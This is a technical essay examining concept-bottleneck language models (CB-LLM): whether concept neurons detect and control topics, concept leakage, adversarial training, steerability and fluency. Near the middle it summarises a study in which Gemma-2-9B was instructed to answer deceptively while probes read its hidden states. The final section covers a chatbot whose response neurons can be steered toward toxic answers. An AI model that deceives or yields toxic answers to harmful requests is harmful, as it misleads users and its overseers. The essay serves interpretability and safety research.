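An older method trains the representation to *increase* the classifier's loss, which rewards making the classifier confidently wrong. If it gives a sports report only a 1% chance of being about sport, its loss is 4.6, compared with 1.39 for a uniform answer. But a classifier that is reliably wrong is still informative, especially with two concepts, where one can reverse its answers. Aiming for uniform probabilities avoids that reward, but assumes that the concepts are about equally common. If 90% of the texts were about sport, a classifier with no information about a particular text would do best to answer 90% sport, and L_e would push the channel away from that harmless answer.

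### Two to fourteen concepts

Sun and colleagues trained a separate generator on each of the four datasets from their classification experiments. To reduce computation, they cut Yelp, AG News and DBpedia to 100,000 texts each. Training then took roughly as long as ordinary fine-tuning of Llama3-8B.

Four generators use class labels as concepts instead of the long lists from ChatGPT. The generators for film reviews and Yelp reviews each have two concept neurons, "positive" and "negative". The one for AG News has four, and the one for DBpedia has 14, such as "company", "athlete", "village" and "album". A fifth model, a chatbot, has two neurons for whether the user's query is benign or harmful and two for whether the response is benign or toxic.

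The generators have far fewer concepts than the classifiers, which have hundreds. Using class labels as concepts made testing easier, because every text came with a correct answer for the concept neurons, and those neurons proved nearly as accurate as a model fine-tuned only to classify. But no single model has both "sport" and "negative", so users can't combine the two to request a negative match report. Sun and colleagues point out that scores from an embedding model could replace the class labels, as they did in the classifiers. The concept loss and the detection loss would probably have to change too, because both assume a single label per text, and a restaurant review can mention both high prices and good food.

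Having so few concepts also makes the unlabelled channel's job harder. To write a decent report about tennis, the model has to track that the subject is tennis rather than football. No concept neuron covers this, so the unlabelled channel has to carry that information. But anyone who can tell from the channel that a text is about tennis can also tell that it is about sport.

In principle, the unlabelled channel could carry detail without revealing whether the text is about sport or business. The same state could stand for tennis in sports reports and for banking in business reports, raising the logits of "racket" and "loan" by 3 each. The sport neuron could then add another 3 to "racket", making it about 20 times as likely as "loan". Training seems unlikely to find such pairings for everything a news writer needs. A model could instead lose some of the detail, or keep information about the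 topic in a form that the linear classifier doesn't detect.

### Can training remove a concept completely?

Sun and colleagues say the adversarial module ensures that the unlabelled channel contains no concept-related knowledge. Their evidence is that setting a concept neuron has much less effect on the text in models trained without the module. This suggests that the module reduces how much the model bypasses the concept neurons, but the comparison doesn't measure how much of the concept is left in the channel.

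Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, measured this for an earlier kind of network. They trained it to read a tweet and predict either its sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. They trained a second network, the adversary, to predict the writer's race, gender or age from the first network's internal representation, while training the first network to make the adversary fail. The race labels were estimates based on the writer's location and words. Each attribute had two equally common values, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

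The adversary's accuracy dropped to about 50%, as intended. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the representation and trained a new network, the attacker, to predict the same attribute from it. The table gives the attacker's accuracy in percent, with and without adversarial training of the representation.

| Main task | Attribute | Without adversarial training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
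| Sentiment | Race | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mention of a user | Race | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mention of a user | Gender | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mention of a user | Age | 59.4 | 57.3 |

Adversarial training removed some of the information, but rather little for gender and age. In the first row, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, so anyone who looked only at that figure would have concluded that the information was gone. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same data. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, the attacker's accuracy was higher, at 59.7%.

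One plausible explanation is that the adversary trains on a representation that keeps changing, whereas the attacker can train for as long as needed on a fixed one. For example, if a channel shrinks all its values to a hundredth, the current classifier's predictions become almost uniform. But no information is lost, and a new classifier with weights a hundred times larger would recover all of it, as would an output layer with larger weights. Elazar and Goldberg found evidence for a different explanation, that rare words may have appeared too seldom in training for the adversary to have much effect on them. The tweets that attackers consistently classified correctly contained rarer words than the tweets on which attackers disagreed.

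Stronger adversaries helped only somewhat. Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, weighted them more heavily in training and used several at once. With five adversaries, the attacker's accuracy on race in the first row fell from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten, the network could no longer learn its main task. No setting worked best for every attribute, and none removed all the information. CB-LLM uses a single linear classifier as its adversary, and the two adversarial terms in its total loss have the same fixed weight as the token loss.

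These results come from small networks and short tweets, so they don't show how much concept information is left in a CB-LLM. A researcher could measure this by freezing the finished model, training a new classifier on the unlabelled channel and testing that classifier on new texts. Elazar and Goldberg recommend this kind of check for anyone who uses adversarial training.

### What a linear classifier misses

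Even a perfectly trained linear classifier would miss some information. Imagine a channel with two units and two equally common concepts. The units are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) in sports texts and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) in business texts, with both pairs equally likely in each case. The average is (0, 0) for both concepts, so a linear classifier minimizes the detection loss by answering 50% every time, which also minimizes the negative-entropy loss. But we can still recover the concept by multiplying the two units, which gives 1 for sports and −1 for business.

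This might seem harmless, because CB-LLM's output layer is linear too and can't multiply units. However, it chooses among many tokens rather than two concepts. Suppose four tokens have these weights from the two units:

- "goal", (3, 3)
- "match", (−3, −3)
- "shares", (3, −3)
- "profit", (−3, 3)

When the units are (1, 1), "goal" gets the logit 6, "match" gets −6 and the other two words get 0, so "goal" is more than 99% likely. When they are (−1, −1), "match" is more than 99% likely. In business texts, the model writes "shares" or "profit". The output therefore almost always fits the topic even without the concept neurons, although a linear classifier on the same units would be only 50% accurate.

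*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) shows more generally that even if no log-linear model (a linear layer followed by softmax) can recover a concept from a representation, the predictions of a log-linear model with more than two classes can reveal the concept, sometimes completely. Both the classifier and the output layer of CB-LLM are log-linear models. The result applies to CB-LLM because its output layer treats each token in the vocabulary as a class, but the theorem doesn't establish whether training actually produces a model that reveals the concept this way.

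*LEACE*, a later paper (2023), offers a more reliable way to do the linear part. Its formula removes a concept from a representation so that, for a broad family of loss functions, no linear predictor can do better than one that ignores the representation. The channel then doesn't have to be trained against a classifier, which avoids the risk that the concept seems to be gone only because the classifier hasn't learned to detect it. But the guarantee covers only linear predictors, so the example with four tokens would satisfy it too. One would also have to reapply the formula as the hidden states changed during training.

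### Readable concepts and usable ones

Removing the concept from the unlabelled channel may not always be necessary. In *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, Ye and Cui (2026) used a simple additional loss to fine-tune a language model so that 16 of the 3,072 numbers in its hidden states indicated which concepts the upcoming text required. The model came to rely on these numbers when generating text, and they worked as switches for its output, so bypass is not certain. The setting differs from CB-LLM's, though, because these numbers are part of the model's hidden states rather than a separate layer just before the output.

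The adversarial loss pushes concepts out of the unlabelled channel, but no loss term keeps other information out of the concept neurons. The sport neuron could still vary slightly with grammar, as in the four-neuron news writer, as long as it stayed higher than the other neurons on sports reports. This is less likely now that the unlabelled channel can carry grammar.

The losses also don't ensure validity, which requires an intervention to stay within states that occurred in training. *The Illusion of Control* (Bing and Shao, 2026) shows how badly steering can fail outside those states in a related design. Its models write reviews with four chosen attributes, such as sentiment and type of cuisine. Each attribute has a code of 32 numbers instead of a single neuron, and the codes adjust the hidden states in every layer of the generator. Small classifiers predict the attributes from the codes.

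To steer these models, Bing and Shao first searched for codes that the classifiers labeled with the desired attributes. They found such codes, but the generated reviews had the right attributes only 41% to 47% of the time, about what chance would give (42.5%). In the models they measured, the codes found by the search were 3 to 7 times as far from the training codes as codes that worked. Keeping the search closer to the training codes raised accuracy above chance. A small network that estimated the average training code for each combination of attributes did better still, with 55% to 76% accuracy on combinations missing from training.

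CB-LLM is simpler, since a concept neuron affects each logit in proportion to the neuron's value. But its output layer was also trained only on values from real texts, so the choice of value still matters.

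## Do the neurons detect the concepts they are named for?

Sun and colleagues tested detection in the generative CB-LLM by prompting it with labelled texts and treating the most active concept neuron as its predicted label. The prediction for a match report is correct if "sport" is the most active of the four news neurons. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same base model, Llama3-8B, directly as a classifier. The table gives accuracy in percent.

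| Dataset | Concept neurons | CB-LLM | CB-LLM without adversarial training | Llama3-8B fine-tuned as a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 2 | 96.38 | 96.76 | 96.92 |
| Yelp | 2 | 98.55 | 98.30 | 98.51 |
| AG News | 4 | 94.39 | 94.18 | 94.93 |
| DBpedia | 14 | 99.24 | 99.34 | 99.19 |

CB-LLM is about half a percentage point less accurate than the classifier on SST2 and AG News, and very slightly more accurate on the other two datasets. On AG News, it misclassifies about 56 reports in 1,000, compared with about 51 for the classifier.

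This is partly to be expected, because the concept loss trains the neurons on the class labels, making the concept layer more or less a classifier attached to Llama 3. The table also shows that the same model can learn to write text at the same time without becoming much worse at classifying it.

### One word at a time

The concept neurons have a value at every position, so we can see how the sentiment they indicate changes as the model processes a review. Sun and colleagues show this for a review containing the phrase "zero complaints". Neither sentiment neuron stands out at "zero", but the indicated sentiment becomes strongly positive at "complaints". In a second review, it becomes strongly negative at "terrible".

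A method that counted good and bad words would probably treat "complaints" as a bad sign. The neuron does better because the hidden state at "complaints" also contains information about "zero". But Llama 3 processes text from left to right, so the neuron's value at "zero" can't depend on what follows. The accuracies in the table are for whole prompts, and we can't tell from the two examples how often the neurons are right halfway through a review.

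### Text in the prompt and text the model writes

All of these accuracies are for existing texts from the four datasets. They don't measure how well the neurons detect concepts in text the model is writing. The steering tests don't measure this either, because Sun and colleagues set the neurons' values themselves.

One could measure detection during writing by letting the model write freely, recording its neurons' activity, and asking people to label the finished texts. The results might be worse than those in the table, because a model's own text can contain repetitions and mistakes that are rare in news reports. They might also be misleadingly good. If the sport neuron became active for no good reason at the start of a text, it could steer the text towards sport. Its activity would then match the human labels only because it had caused the topic it was supposed to detect.

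### Detecting a concept without using it

In the toy model with bypass, the sport neuron detected sports reports but had no effect on the probability of "goal". The table shows a milder case in CB-LLM, which detects concepts about as well without adversarial training as with it, and slightly better on DBpedia, but is much harder to steer without it. So detection accuracy doesn't measure whether the output depends on the neuron.

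Researchers who train probes on ordinary models have known about this problem for years. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one network only on past-tense sentences, so that tense could not help with the task. They then trained a probe to tell past from present using the network's internal representation of a sentence. The probe was 82.8% accurate, compared with 82.9% for a probe of a network trained on equally many sentences of mixed tense, and 50% for guessing.

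Much of this information came from the ready-made lists of numbers that represented the words at the start of training. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random lists instead, accuracy fell to about 63% for both networks, still above chance. In a simpler experiment, networks had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random, so it didn't help with the task. A probe could still identify the strings containing it with accuracy well above chance, though smaller networks kept less of this information.

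These networks are old and small, but Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar gap in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model from Google. They instructed the model to answer deceptively when asked whether statements were true or false, and examined a probe that predicts from its hidden states whether a statement is true. They then used a sparse autoencoder to split those states into 16,384 features, and ranked the features both by how closely they aligned with the probe and by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" responded to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

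Removing features that ranked highly in both lists changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe relied on changed about 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The probe-only features had a larger effect on the probe's own reading. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, the gap in changed answers narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. The probe's features therefore had some effect on the answers, but reading them was a poor guide to what drove the answers.

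Concept neurons have one advantage over probes. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that probes reading different directions in the hidden state can be equally accurate, so their accuracy doesn't show which direction the model uses, if any. A concept neuron reads one fixed direction, and its weights to the tokens can be inspected. If those weights are all zero, the neuron is only a probe inside the model.

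### A neuron that carries more than its name

A neuron can also be accurate, have large weights, and still mislead the reader. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" variable that also encodes gender. Suppose the sport neuron has the value 2.2 in reports on men's matches, 1.8 in reports on women's matches, and 0 in all other reports. It detects sport perfectly. Now suppose its weight is 5 for "he" and 0 for "she", and that the rest of the model contributes −10 to "he" and 0 to "she" in sports reports. Then

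- in a report on men, "he" gets 2.2 × 5 − 10 = 1, which makes it 73% likely if these are the only two choices
- in a report on women, "he" gets 1.8 × 5 − 10 = −1, which makes it 27% likely

The output layer uses the sport neuron to predict pronouns, so raising the neuron's activation to 3 to get more text about sport also makes "he" more than 99% likely.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes two kinds of concept leakage. They can be defined with mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let C_i be the true label of concept i, Ĉ_i the neuron's value, and Y the output, which in a text generator is the next token.

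- Inter-concept leakage: I(Ĉ_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j), so the neuron reveals more about another concept j than its own concept does.
- Task leakage: I(Ĉ_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y), so the neuron reveals more about the output than its own concept does.

The comparison with the true label matters because concepts can be correlated. If most sports reports were about men, even a neuron that detected only sport would help predict gender. It leaks information about gender only if it predicts gender better than the true sport label does. A sport neuron that varies with grammar, as in the four-neuron news writer, is a case of task leakage.

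Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, explains why accuracy can't reveal such a mixture. Let T be 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not, let N be the same for some other attribute, and consider the score

s = T + αN, with α between 0 and 1

Every text with the concept scores at least 1, and every text without it scores at most α. The score therefore separates the two groups perfectly, even though its value changes with N.

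Klein trained probes to distinguish biographies of surgeons from biographies of nurses, using sets in which 90% of the surgeons were men and 90% of the nurses were women. On the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B, 65 of the 70 standard probes were statistically as accurate as the best one. Klein then had a language model swap only the pronouns, gendered nouns and first names in the biographies. This moved the score towards the other occupation by 9% to 42% of the average gap between surgeons' and nurses' scores, depending on the probe. The shift mostly disappeared when the probes were trained on sets in which men and women were equally common in both occupations.

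The training data mattered more than any natural connection between the attributes. Words such as "I" and "my" are about equally common in positive and negative product reviews. But when Klein picked training reviews so that these words were more common in negative ones, the probes' sentiment scores came to depend on them. Klein studied probes, but a concept neuron is also a weighted sum of hidden-state entries trained to match labels, so it could learn a similar dependence. A test set with the same correlations as the training set wouldn't reveal it.

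### Why leakage is hard to prevent

Leakage can occur even when the concept layer is trained first, without reference to the final task. Joint training, which rewards neurons for carrying any information useful to the task, therefore can't be the only cause. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a network on images of handwritten digits, leaving out every four and five, to answer two questions, "is it a 4?" and "is it a 5?". The right answer was always no. A second network then had to predict from these two answers alone whether the digit was odd or even. It was right 69% of the time, instead of the expected 50%.

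The first network answered with probabilities rather than yes or no, and even a small probability carries information. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so the network might give the 9 a 2% chance of being a 4 and the 0 a 0.1% chance (these numbers are invented). The second network can use that difference, even though both answers amount to "no".

Mahinpei and colleagues also tried adding unlabelled units, as CB-LLM does. Their data had three independent yes/no concepts, and the task was to say whether at least two were true. A model with neurons for only two of the concepts scored 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network given the true answers for those two concepts scored only 0.875, so the neurons must have carried information about the third. An added unlabelled unit could have represented the third concept, but it didn't reliably learn it and sometimes carried information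 about the other two instead. CB-LLM's unlabelled channel may therefore reduce the need for leakage, but it doesn't rule leakage out. Making the units uncorrelated didn't prevent leakage either, since uncorrelated numbers can still share information.

A more drastic remedy is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before passing it on. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), models with graded concepts scored well on artificial tasks for which the concepts were useless, and their scores fell to about 50% when the concepts were rounded. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) treats rounded, separately trained concepts as free of leakage by definition. It also notes that graded concepts leak more easily when the concept loss has little weight. However, Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless yes/no questions can capture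 a lot about an image, so rounded concepts can predict the output well even if none of them is related to it. Rounding would also remove gradations that someone reading CB-LLM's neurons might want, such as the difference between a mildly and a strongly positive review.

### Training with the true concepts

Another approach changes what the output layer learns from. Koh and colleagues' separately trained bird model learned to predict species from the true attributes rather than the predicted ones, so it had no leaked information to exploit. Espinosa Zarlenga extends this to models with an unlabelled channel by adding a loss:

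L_int = the average of −log P(y | concepts set to their true values, all else as computed)

He tested it on the bird photographs with only 22 concepts and 500 unlabelled units. This model identified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for a strict bottleneck trained on true concepts. It detected the concepts about as well as the strict bottleneck did, and correcting them improved its predictions. For each species, he compared the five largest weights in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five belonged to the same concepts, nearly as many as in two strict bottlenecks with different random starting points (4.5). Without the extra loss, the average fell to 2.0.

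He concludes that some leakage is benign, and even necessary when the list of concepts is incomplete. This is a persuasive defence of unlabelled channels, which he counts as a form of leakage, but a less persuasive one of a sport neuron that carries gender. His main example keeps most of the extra information in separate units, which a reader at least knows are unlabelled.

Applying this loss to a text generator would mean setting the sport neuron to the same value, say 2, for every sports report while the model learns to predict tokens. The output layer could then no longer learn to choose pronouns from small differences in the neuron's value, and it would have been trained with the value 2. But the neuron's readings could still vary with gender, so the loss would help steering more than detection.

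### Picking a winner and finding everything present

The four datasets make detection easier than it would be in open text. Each text has exactly one correct label, and CB-LLM only has to activate that label's neuron more than the others. The most active neuron always sets the label, so the news model would classify even a soup recipe as world, sport, business or technology. A report on the sale of a football club belongs to both sport and business, but the dataset accepts only one label.

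Concepts in open text overlap much more. Madsen and colleagues' examples range from politics to state elections to ranked-choice ballot counting, and one article can be about all three. Several neurons should then be active at once, so each needs its own threshold for "present". A value of 0.5 might be unusually high for one neuron and ordinary for another. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) addresses this for ordinary neurons in a model that writes computer code by measuring each response in units of that neuron's normal variation. He also compares a word in its relevant role with the same word elsewhere, such as "for" when it starts a loop and "for" in a comment. A similar test for the sport neuron would compare "striker" in sports reports with "striker" in reports on labour disputes, where it means someone who has stopped work.

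When concepts are rare, even a small error rate can also make false detections outnumber correct ones. Suppose a model has 33,000 concepts, ten of them are present in a passage, and each neuron for an absent concept has a 1% chance of being active. Even if the model finds all ten, it also reports about 330 that aren't there, so only 3% of its detections are right. Yet each neuron is at least 99% accurate, which would be an excellent score in the table above.

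Overlapping concepts also tend to occur together, which makes leakage between them more likely. For example, restaurants with good food often have good service. Klein trained probes to detect sentiment about service, using reviews in which it matched sentiment about food 90% of the time, then tested them on reviews that people had edited to reverse only the opinion of the food. Among the most accurate probes for Qwen2.5-7B, these edits moved the service score between 54% and 83% of the way to the opposite sentiment. Training on reviews without the correlation reduced the effect but didn't always remove it.

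Even a neuron that seems to track only one concept may affect others when someone changes its value. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences that were each labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They trained sparse autoencoders on two language models' hidden states for these sentences and found that most features tracked only one property. But when they steered the feature that best matched a property, other properties of the output often changed too.

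## Does setting a neuron change what the model writes?

In CB-LLM, setting a concept neuron to a high value usually gives the text the intended topic or sentiment. Sun and colleagues tested this without prompts, starting each sample from only the start-of-text marker. For each class in a dataset, they set that class's neuron to 100 and all other concept neurons to 0, then generated several 100-token samples. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned as a classifier assigned each sample to a class. The steerability score is the share of samples assigned to the intended class.

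Without a prompt, every sample starts from the same hidden state, so when the model chooses the first token, the neuron values are the only systematic difference between a sample meant to be about sport and one meant to be about business.

### What a value of 100 does to the logits

A concept neuron adds its value times a weight to each token's logit. Suppose the weight from the sport neuron to "match" is 0.05 (an invented number). At a value of 100, the neuron adds 5 to the logit, which multiplies the odds of "match" by e⁵, or about 148, if the other logits stay the same. A probability of 1% would rise to about 60%. A word that grammar makes very unlikely stays unlikely, as "korea" did after "ate".

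This depends on the weights being small. A weight of 0.2 would add 20 to the logit and multiply the odds by about 485 million. Even a word with a one-in-a-million chance would then have a probability above 99%, and the model would write it over and over. A weight of 0.01 would multiply the odds by only 2.7.

Sun and colleagues list the ten tokens most strongly connected to each neuron in the AG News and DBpedia models, and these tokens are closely related to the neurons' concepts. But the researchers left out tokens they considered meaningless. Steering raises the logits of those tokens too, so the lists make the neurons' effects look somewhat more closely related to their concepts than they are.

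Steering holds the neurons' values fixed, so they add the same amounts to the same tokens at every position. Everything that changes from one position to the next, including grammar, has to come from the unlabelled channel. The intervention happens after Llama 3's last layer, so it affects later hidden states only through the words the model writes. The steerability score includes this indirect effect.

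### Results with and without adversarial training

The next table gives the steerability scores in percent. If the neurons had no effect and each class had the same number of samples, the average score would be 100% divided by the number of classes, even if the classifier called every review positive.

| Dataset | Concept neurons | CB-LLM | CB-LLM without adversarial training | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
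| SST2 | 2 | 82 | 57 | 50 |
| Yelp | 2 | 95 | 69 | 50 |
| AG News | 4 | 85 | 52 | 25 |
| DBpedia | 14 | 76 | 21 | 7 |

Adversarial training, which pushes concept information out of the unlabelled channel, raises the score by 25 to 55 percentage points but has almost no effect on detection. These gains are therefore the best evidence that adversarial training makes the output depend more on the concept neurons.

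Without adversarial training, the neurons still had some control over the text, but much less than with it. Sun and colleagues describe the steerability of these models as close to random, which is fair for SST2. But the score is 19 points above chance on Yelp, twice chance on AG News and three times chance on DBpedia. The DBpedia score, 21%, is still only about 15% of the way from chance to a perfect score.

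Sun and colleagues don't give the number of samples, so it is hard to tell whether even the SST2 score of 57% differs from chance. With 100 samples, the standard error would be about 5 points, and the score could easily be luck. With 1,000 samples, the error would be about 1.6 points, and luck would be a poor explanation.

They also built CB-LLMs from two other base models, though without repeating the comparison with and without adversarial training. The scores were again well above chance:

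| Base model | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 82 | 95 | 85 | 76 |
| Llama2-13B | 86 | 93 | 90 | 89 |
| Mistral-7B | 82 | 83 | 62 | 85 |

Mistral-7B reached only 62% on AG News, although the same four neurons detected the topic of existing news reports with 94.3% accuracy. So even with adversarial training, neurons that detect a topic well don't necessarily control the topic of generated text well.

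Sun and colleagues presented these results in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Bing and Shao later ran the original test script on the published Yelp model and got 95.0%, the reported score. This rules out a reporting error for that dataset. They used the same neuron values and classifier, so we can't judge from this result whether the test itself is good.

### Is the text as fluent?

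To measure fluency, Sun and colleagues had the original Llama3-8B compute the perplexity of text that the CB-LLMs wrote without a prompt. A perplexity of 13 means that Llama 3 was on average as uncertain about the next token as if it had to choose among 13 equally likely ones. They compared CB-LLM with an ordinary Llama3-8B fine-tuned on the same data:

| Dataset | CB-LLM | CB-LLM without adversarial training | Ordinary fine-tuned Llama3-8B |
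|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 116.22 | 59.19 | 84.70 |
| Yelp | 13.03 | 12.39 | 6.62 |
| AG News | 18.25 | 17.93 | 12.52 |
| DBpedia | 37.59 | 35.13 | 41.50 |

The CB-LLM paper concludes that CB-LLM's perplexity is similar to the ordinary model's and that interpretability doesn't compromise quality. CB-LLM's perplexity is slightly lower (better) on DBpedia, but it is 37% higher on SST2, 46% higher on AG News, and nearly twice as high on Yelp. Llama 3 gives a typical token in the ordinary model's Yelp reviews a probability of about 15%, compared with about 8% for one in CB-LLM's reviews. With the other two base models included, CB-LLM has the higher perplexity in 10 of 12 comparisons. The largest gap is for Llama2-13B on SST2, where CB-LLM's perplexity is 78.86 and the ordinary model's is 31.29.

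Sun and colleagues argue that small differences in perplexity don't matter because the perplexity of text that isn't fluent can quickly rise to around 500. This is a good reason to think that CB-LLM's Yelp reviews aren't gibberish, but a weaker reason to think they are as good as the ordinary model's, since text can get noticeably worse long before it becomes gibberish.

The same perplexity can also mean different things on different datasets. The SST2 texts are lowercase fragments of film reviews with spaces before the punctuation, which may be why even the ordinary model has a perplexity of 84.70 on that dataset. A Yelp review with that perplexity would probably read much worse.

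Lower perplexity also isn't always better. The ordinary model might get 6.62 on Yelp partly by repeating phrases that appear in thousands of reviews, and if so, readers might prefer CB-LLM's less predictable text. Testing this would require asking people to compare the generated reviews. Sun and colleagues had crowd workers rate the classifiers' neurons and explanations, but not the generated text.

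On Yelp and AG News, perplexity was nearly as high without adversarial training, so adversarial training isn't the main source of the difference there. On SST2, however, the model with adversarial training has almost twice the perplexity of the one without. That is a considerable increase in exchange for raising the steerability score from 57% to 82%, if perplexity and steerability were measured on the same kind of text.

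The perplexities reported for CB-LLM may not measure how fluent its steered text is. Sun and colleagues say that the samples for the perplexity test were written without a prompt, but not whether any neuron was set to 100. They may have left the neurons alone, since the test compares CB-LLM with an ordinary model, which has no concept neurons to set. On the project page, they write that improved interpretability and steerability come without a loss of generation quality. To support that claim for steering, they would need perplexities from steered samples.

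Results from other models suggest this is worth checking. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026), a language model rated the presence of a concept and the fluency of the text at various steering strengths. Fluency fell as the strength increased, though less in a model with interpretable layers than in an ordinary one. Madsen and colleagues also found that steering Steerling-8B made its text worse. Testing a single setting of 100 doesn't show what happens at lower values, which a user who wants mildly positive reviews or slightly more sports news would need to know.

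### Is 100 a normal value?

Sun and colleagues don't say how they chose 100 or what values the neurons take on real texts, so it is unclear whether 100 is far outside the normal range. When Koh and colleagues corrected the attributes of birds, they took their high values from the training data. Setting the other neurons to 0 isn't a problem, because ReLU turns every negative value into 0 during normal use.

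The training losses don't settle the question. The concept loss rewards a neuron for being higher than the others, but the reward for widening its lead soon becomes tiny. With two neurons, a lead of 5 gives a loss of about 0.007, and a lead of 10 gives about 0.00005. This suggests values far below 100 would be enough.

The penalty on the output weights, by contrast, favors larger neuron values. If training doubled all the values of the sport neuron and halved its output weights, every logit would stay the same, but the penalty would be lower. The concept loss on sports reports would usually be lower too. Only a measurement can show how far training increased the values. One could run the model on the training texts and record the highest value of each neuron.

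If 100 is much higher than the neuron's normal value, the text may rely too heavily on a few words. Suppose the sport neuron normally reaches 10 in sports reports, with weights of 0.05 to "match" and 0.08 to "striker". At 10, the neuron adds 0.5 to the logit of "match" and 0.8 to that of "striker", which multiplies the probability of "striker" relative to "match" by about 1.35. At 100, it adds 5 and 8, which multiplies that relative probability by about 20.

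Setting a neuron to a high value can also make it seem more important than it normally is. If the sport neuron usually has the value 2, a weight of 0.05 adds only 0.1 to the logit of "match" and raises the odds of that word by about 11%. The model could then rely almost entirely on the unlabelled channel to write sports reports and still respond strongly when the neuron is set to 100. A high steerability score therefore shows that setting the neuron can control the text, but it is weaker evidence that the neuron shapes the text when nobody intervenes.

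### A classifier as the only judge

The steerability score depends entirely on the RoBERTa classifier, which has to assign even meaningless text to one of the classes. Bing and Shao showed that this can make the score misleading. They trained a model of their own design, also based on Llama3-8B, on Yelp reviews and steered it with codes far from those in training. The resulting text had a perplexity of 432, compared with 17 for text steered with the code of a real review. The RoBERTa classifier from the CB-LLM test still gave the high-perplexity text a steerability score of 91.6%, while another classifier, DistilBERT, gave it 50.0%.

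Bing and Shao attribute the high score to RoBERTa labeling degraded text as positive by default, but their own breakdown doesn't quite fit this. RoBERTa assigned the intended sentiment to all of the samples meant to be positive and 83% of those meant to be negative. If it had called everything positive, it would have got none of the negative samples right and scored 50% overall. It seems more likely that the degraded text still contained some words that hinted at the intended sentiment, which RoBERTa detected and DistilBERT didn't. Under either explanation, text can score above 90% on steerability and still be badly degraded.

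The choice of classifier matters for fluent text too. When Bing and Shao steered their model with a code estimated from the training data, it scored 96.4% with RoBERTa as the classifier and 91.5% with DistilBERT. This 4.9-point difference is much larger than the model's 1.4-point lead over CB-LLM in the RoBERTa test.

It is unclear whether CB-LLM's Yelp perplexity of 13.03 was measured on steered samples. If it was, it would be good evidence that the steered reviews are fluent. Until that is known, the high steerability score and low perplexity don't together show that the model writes fluently on the chosen topic, although it may.

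Even a fluent sample could be classified as the intended topic and still disappoint a human reader. For example, sports reports in AG News often contain results such as "6-4, 6-2", so a steered model's output could be classified as sport even if it only listed scores and never reported on a match. Human readers could judge whether each sample is really about sport and whether it makes sense as a news report.

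### Prompts and combinations

Generating text without a prompt is an easy test of control because there is no earlier text to conflict with the neuron's setting. Suppose a user supplies the first paragraph of an article on interest rates and sets the sport neuron to 100. The model might change the subject abruptly, find a connection such as the debts of football clubs, or write about banks in sports vocabulary. The classifier might label all three results as sport, although only the second is likely to be useful.

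Sun and colleagues also set only one neuron at a time. To get an article on the sale of a football club, one might set both sport and business to 50. Because the output layer is linear, the two neurons together would add to each token's score the average of what sport at 100 and business at 100 would each add alone. This would make words from both fields more likely, but nothing in the sum would make the model connect them. It could write about the sale, or it could alternate between match results and share prices.

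The reviews with four attributes that Bing and Shao generated give some idea of how hard combinations can be. For one combination that was missing from training, their best method achieved these accuracies with a Llama model of about one billion parameters:

| Attribute | Accuracy (%) | Chance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 98.1 | 50 |
| Tense | 75.0 | 50 |
| Writer's gender, as labelled in the dataset | 67.6 | 50 |
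| Cuisine | 64.9 | 20 |

The concept neurons in the Yelp and SST2 models also control sentiment, which may be one of the easier things to steer. If the errors in the four attributes were independent, only about a third of the reviews would have all four right. CB-LLM is built differently, so it might handle combinations better or worse, but its results for single concepts don't show which.

### A chatbot with neurons for toxicity

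Sun and colleagues did use prompts in one case, a chatbot built to show how concept neurons could make a model safer. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B on the combined ToxicDPOqa and toxic-chat datasets, with two concept neurons for the user's query and two for the response. On the test set, the query neurons distinguished harmful queries from benign ones with 99.96% accuracy. Setting the response neurons produced the intended kind of response, benign or toxic, in 91.37% of cases. In one example, the harmful-query neuron activates on a request containing the words "kill" and "people", and a user can then steer the chatbot towards a benign or a toxic answer.

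The neurons that detect harm are therefore separate from the ones that control the response. Turning off the harmful-query neuron would hide the warning, but Sun and colleagues didn't train that neuron to determine the answer. To turn the chatbot into a safety system, someone would have to add a rule outside the model. For example, a program could set the benign-response neuron to 100 and the toxic-response neuron to 0 whenever the harmful-query neuron was more active than the benign-query neuron.

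In such a system, steering would be less reliable than detection. Detection failed in about 4 of 10,000 cases, while steering failed in about 860. It is unclear how many of the steering failures would be dangerous, because the 91.37% success rate isn't broken down into attempts to get benign responses and attempts to get toxic ones. If half of the attempts were of each kind, the success rate for benign responses could be anywhere from about 83% to 100%. At 83%, roughly one in six harmful queries would still get a toxic answer even after the system had recognised them.

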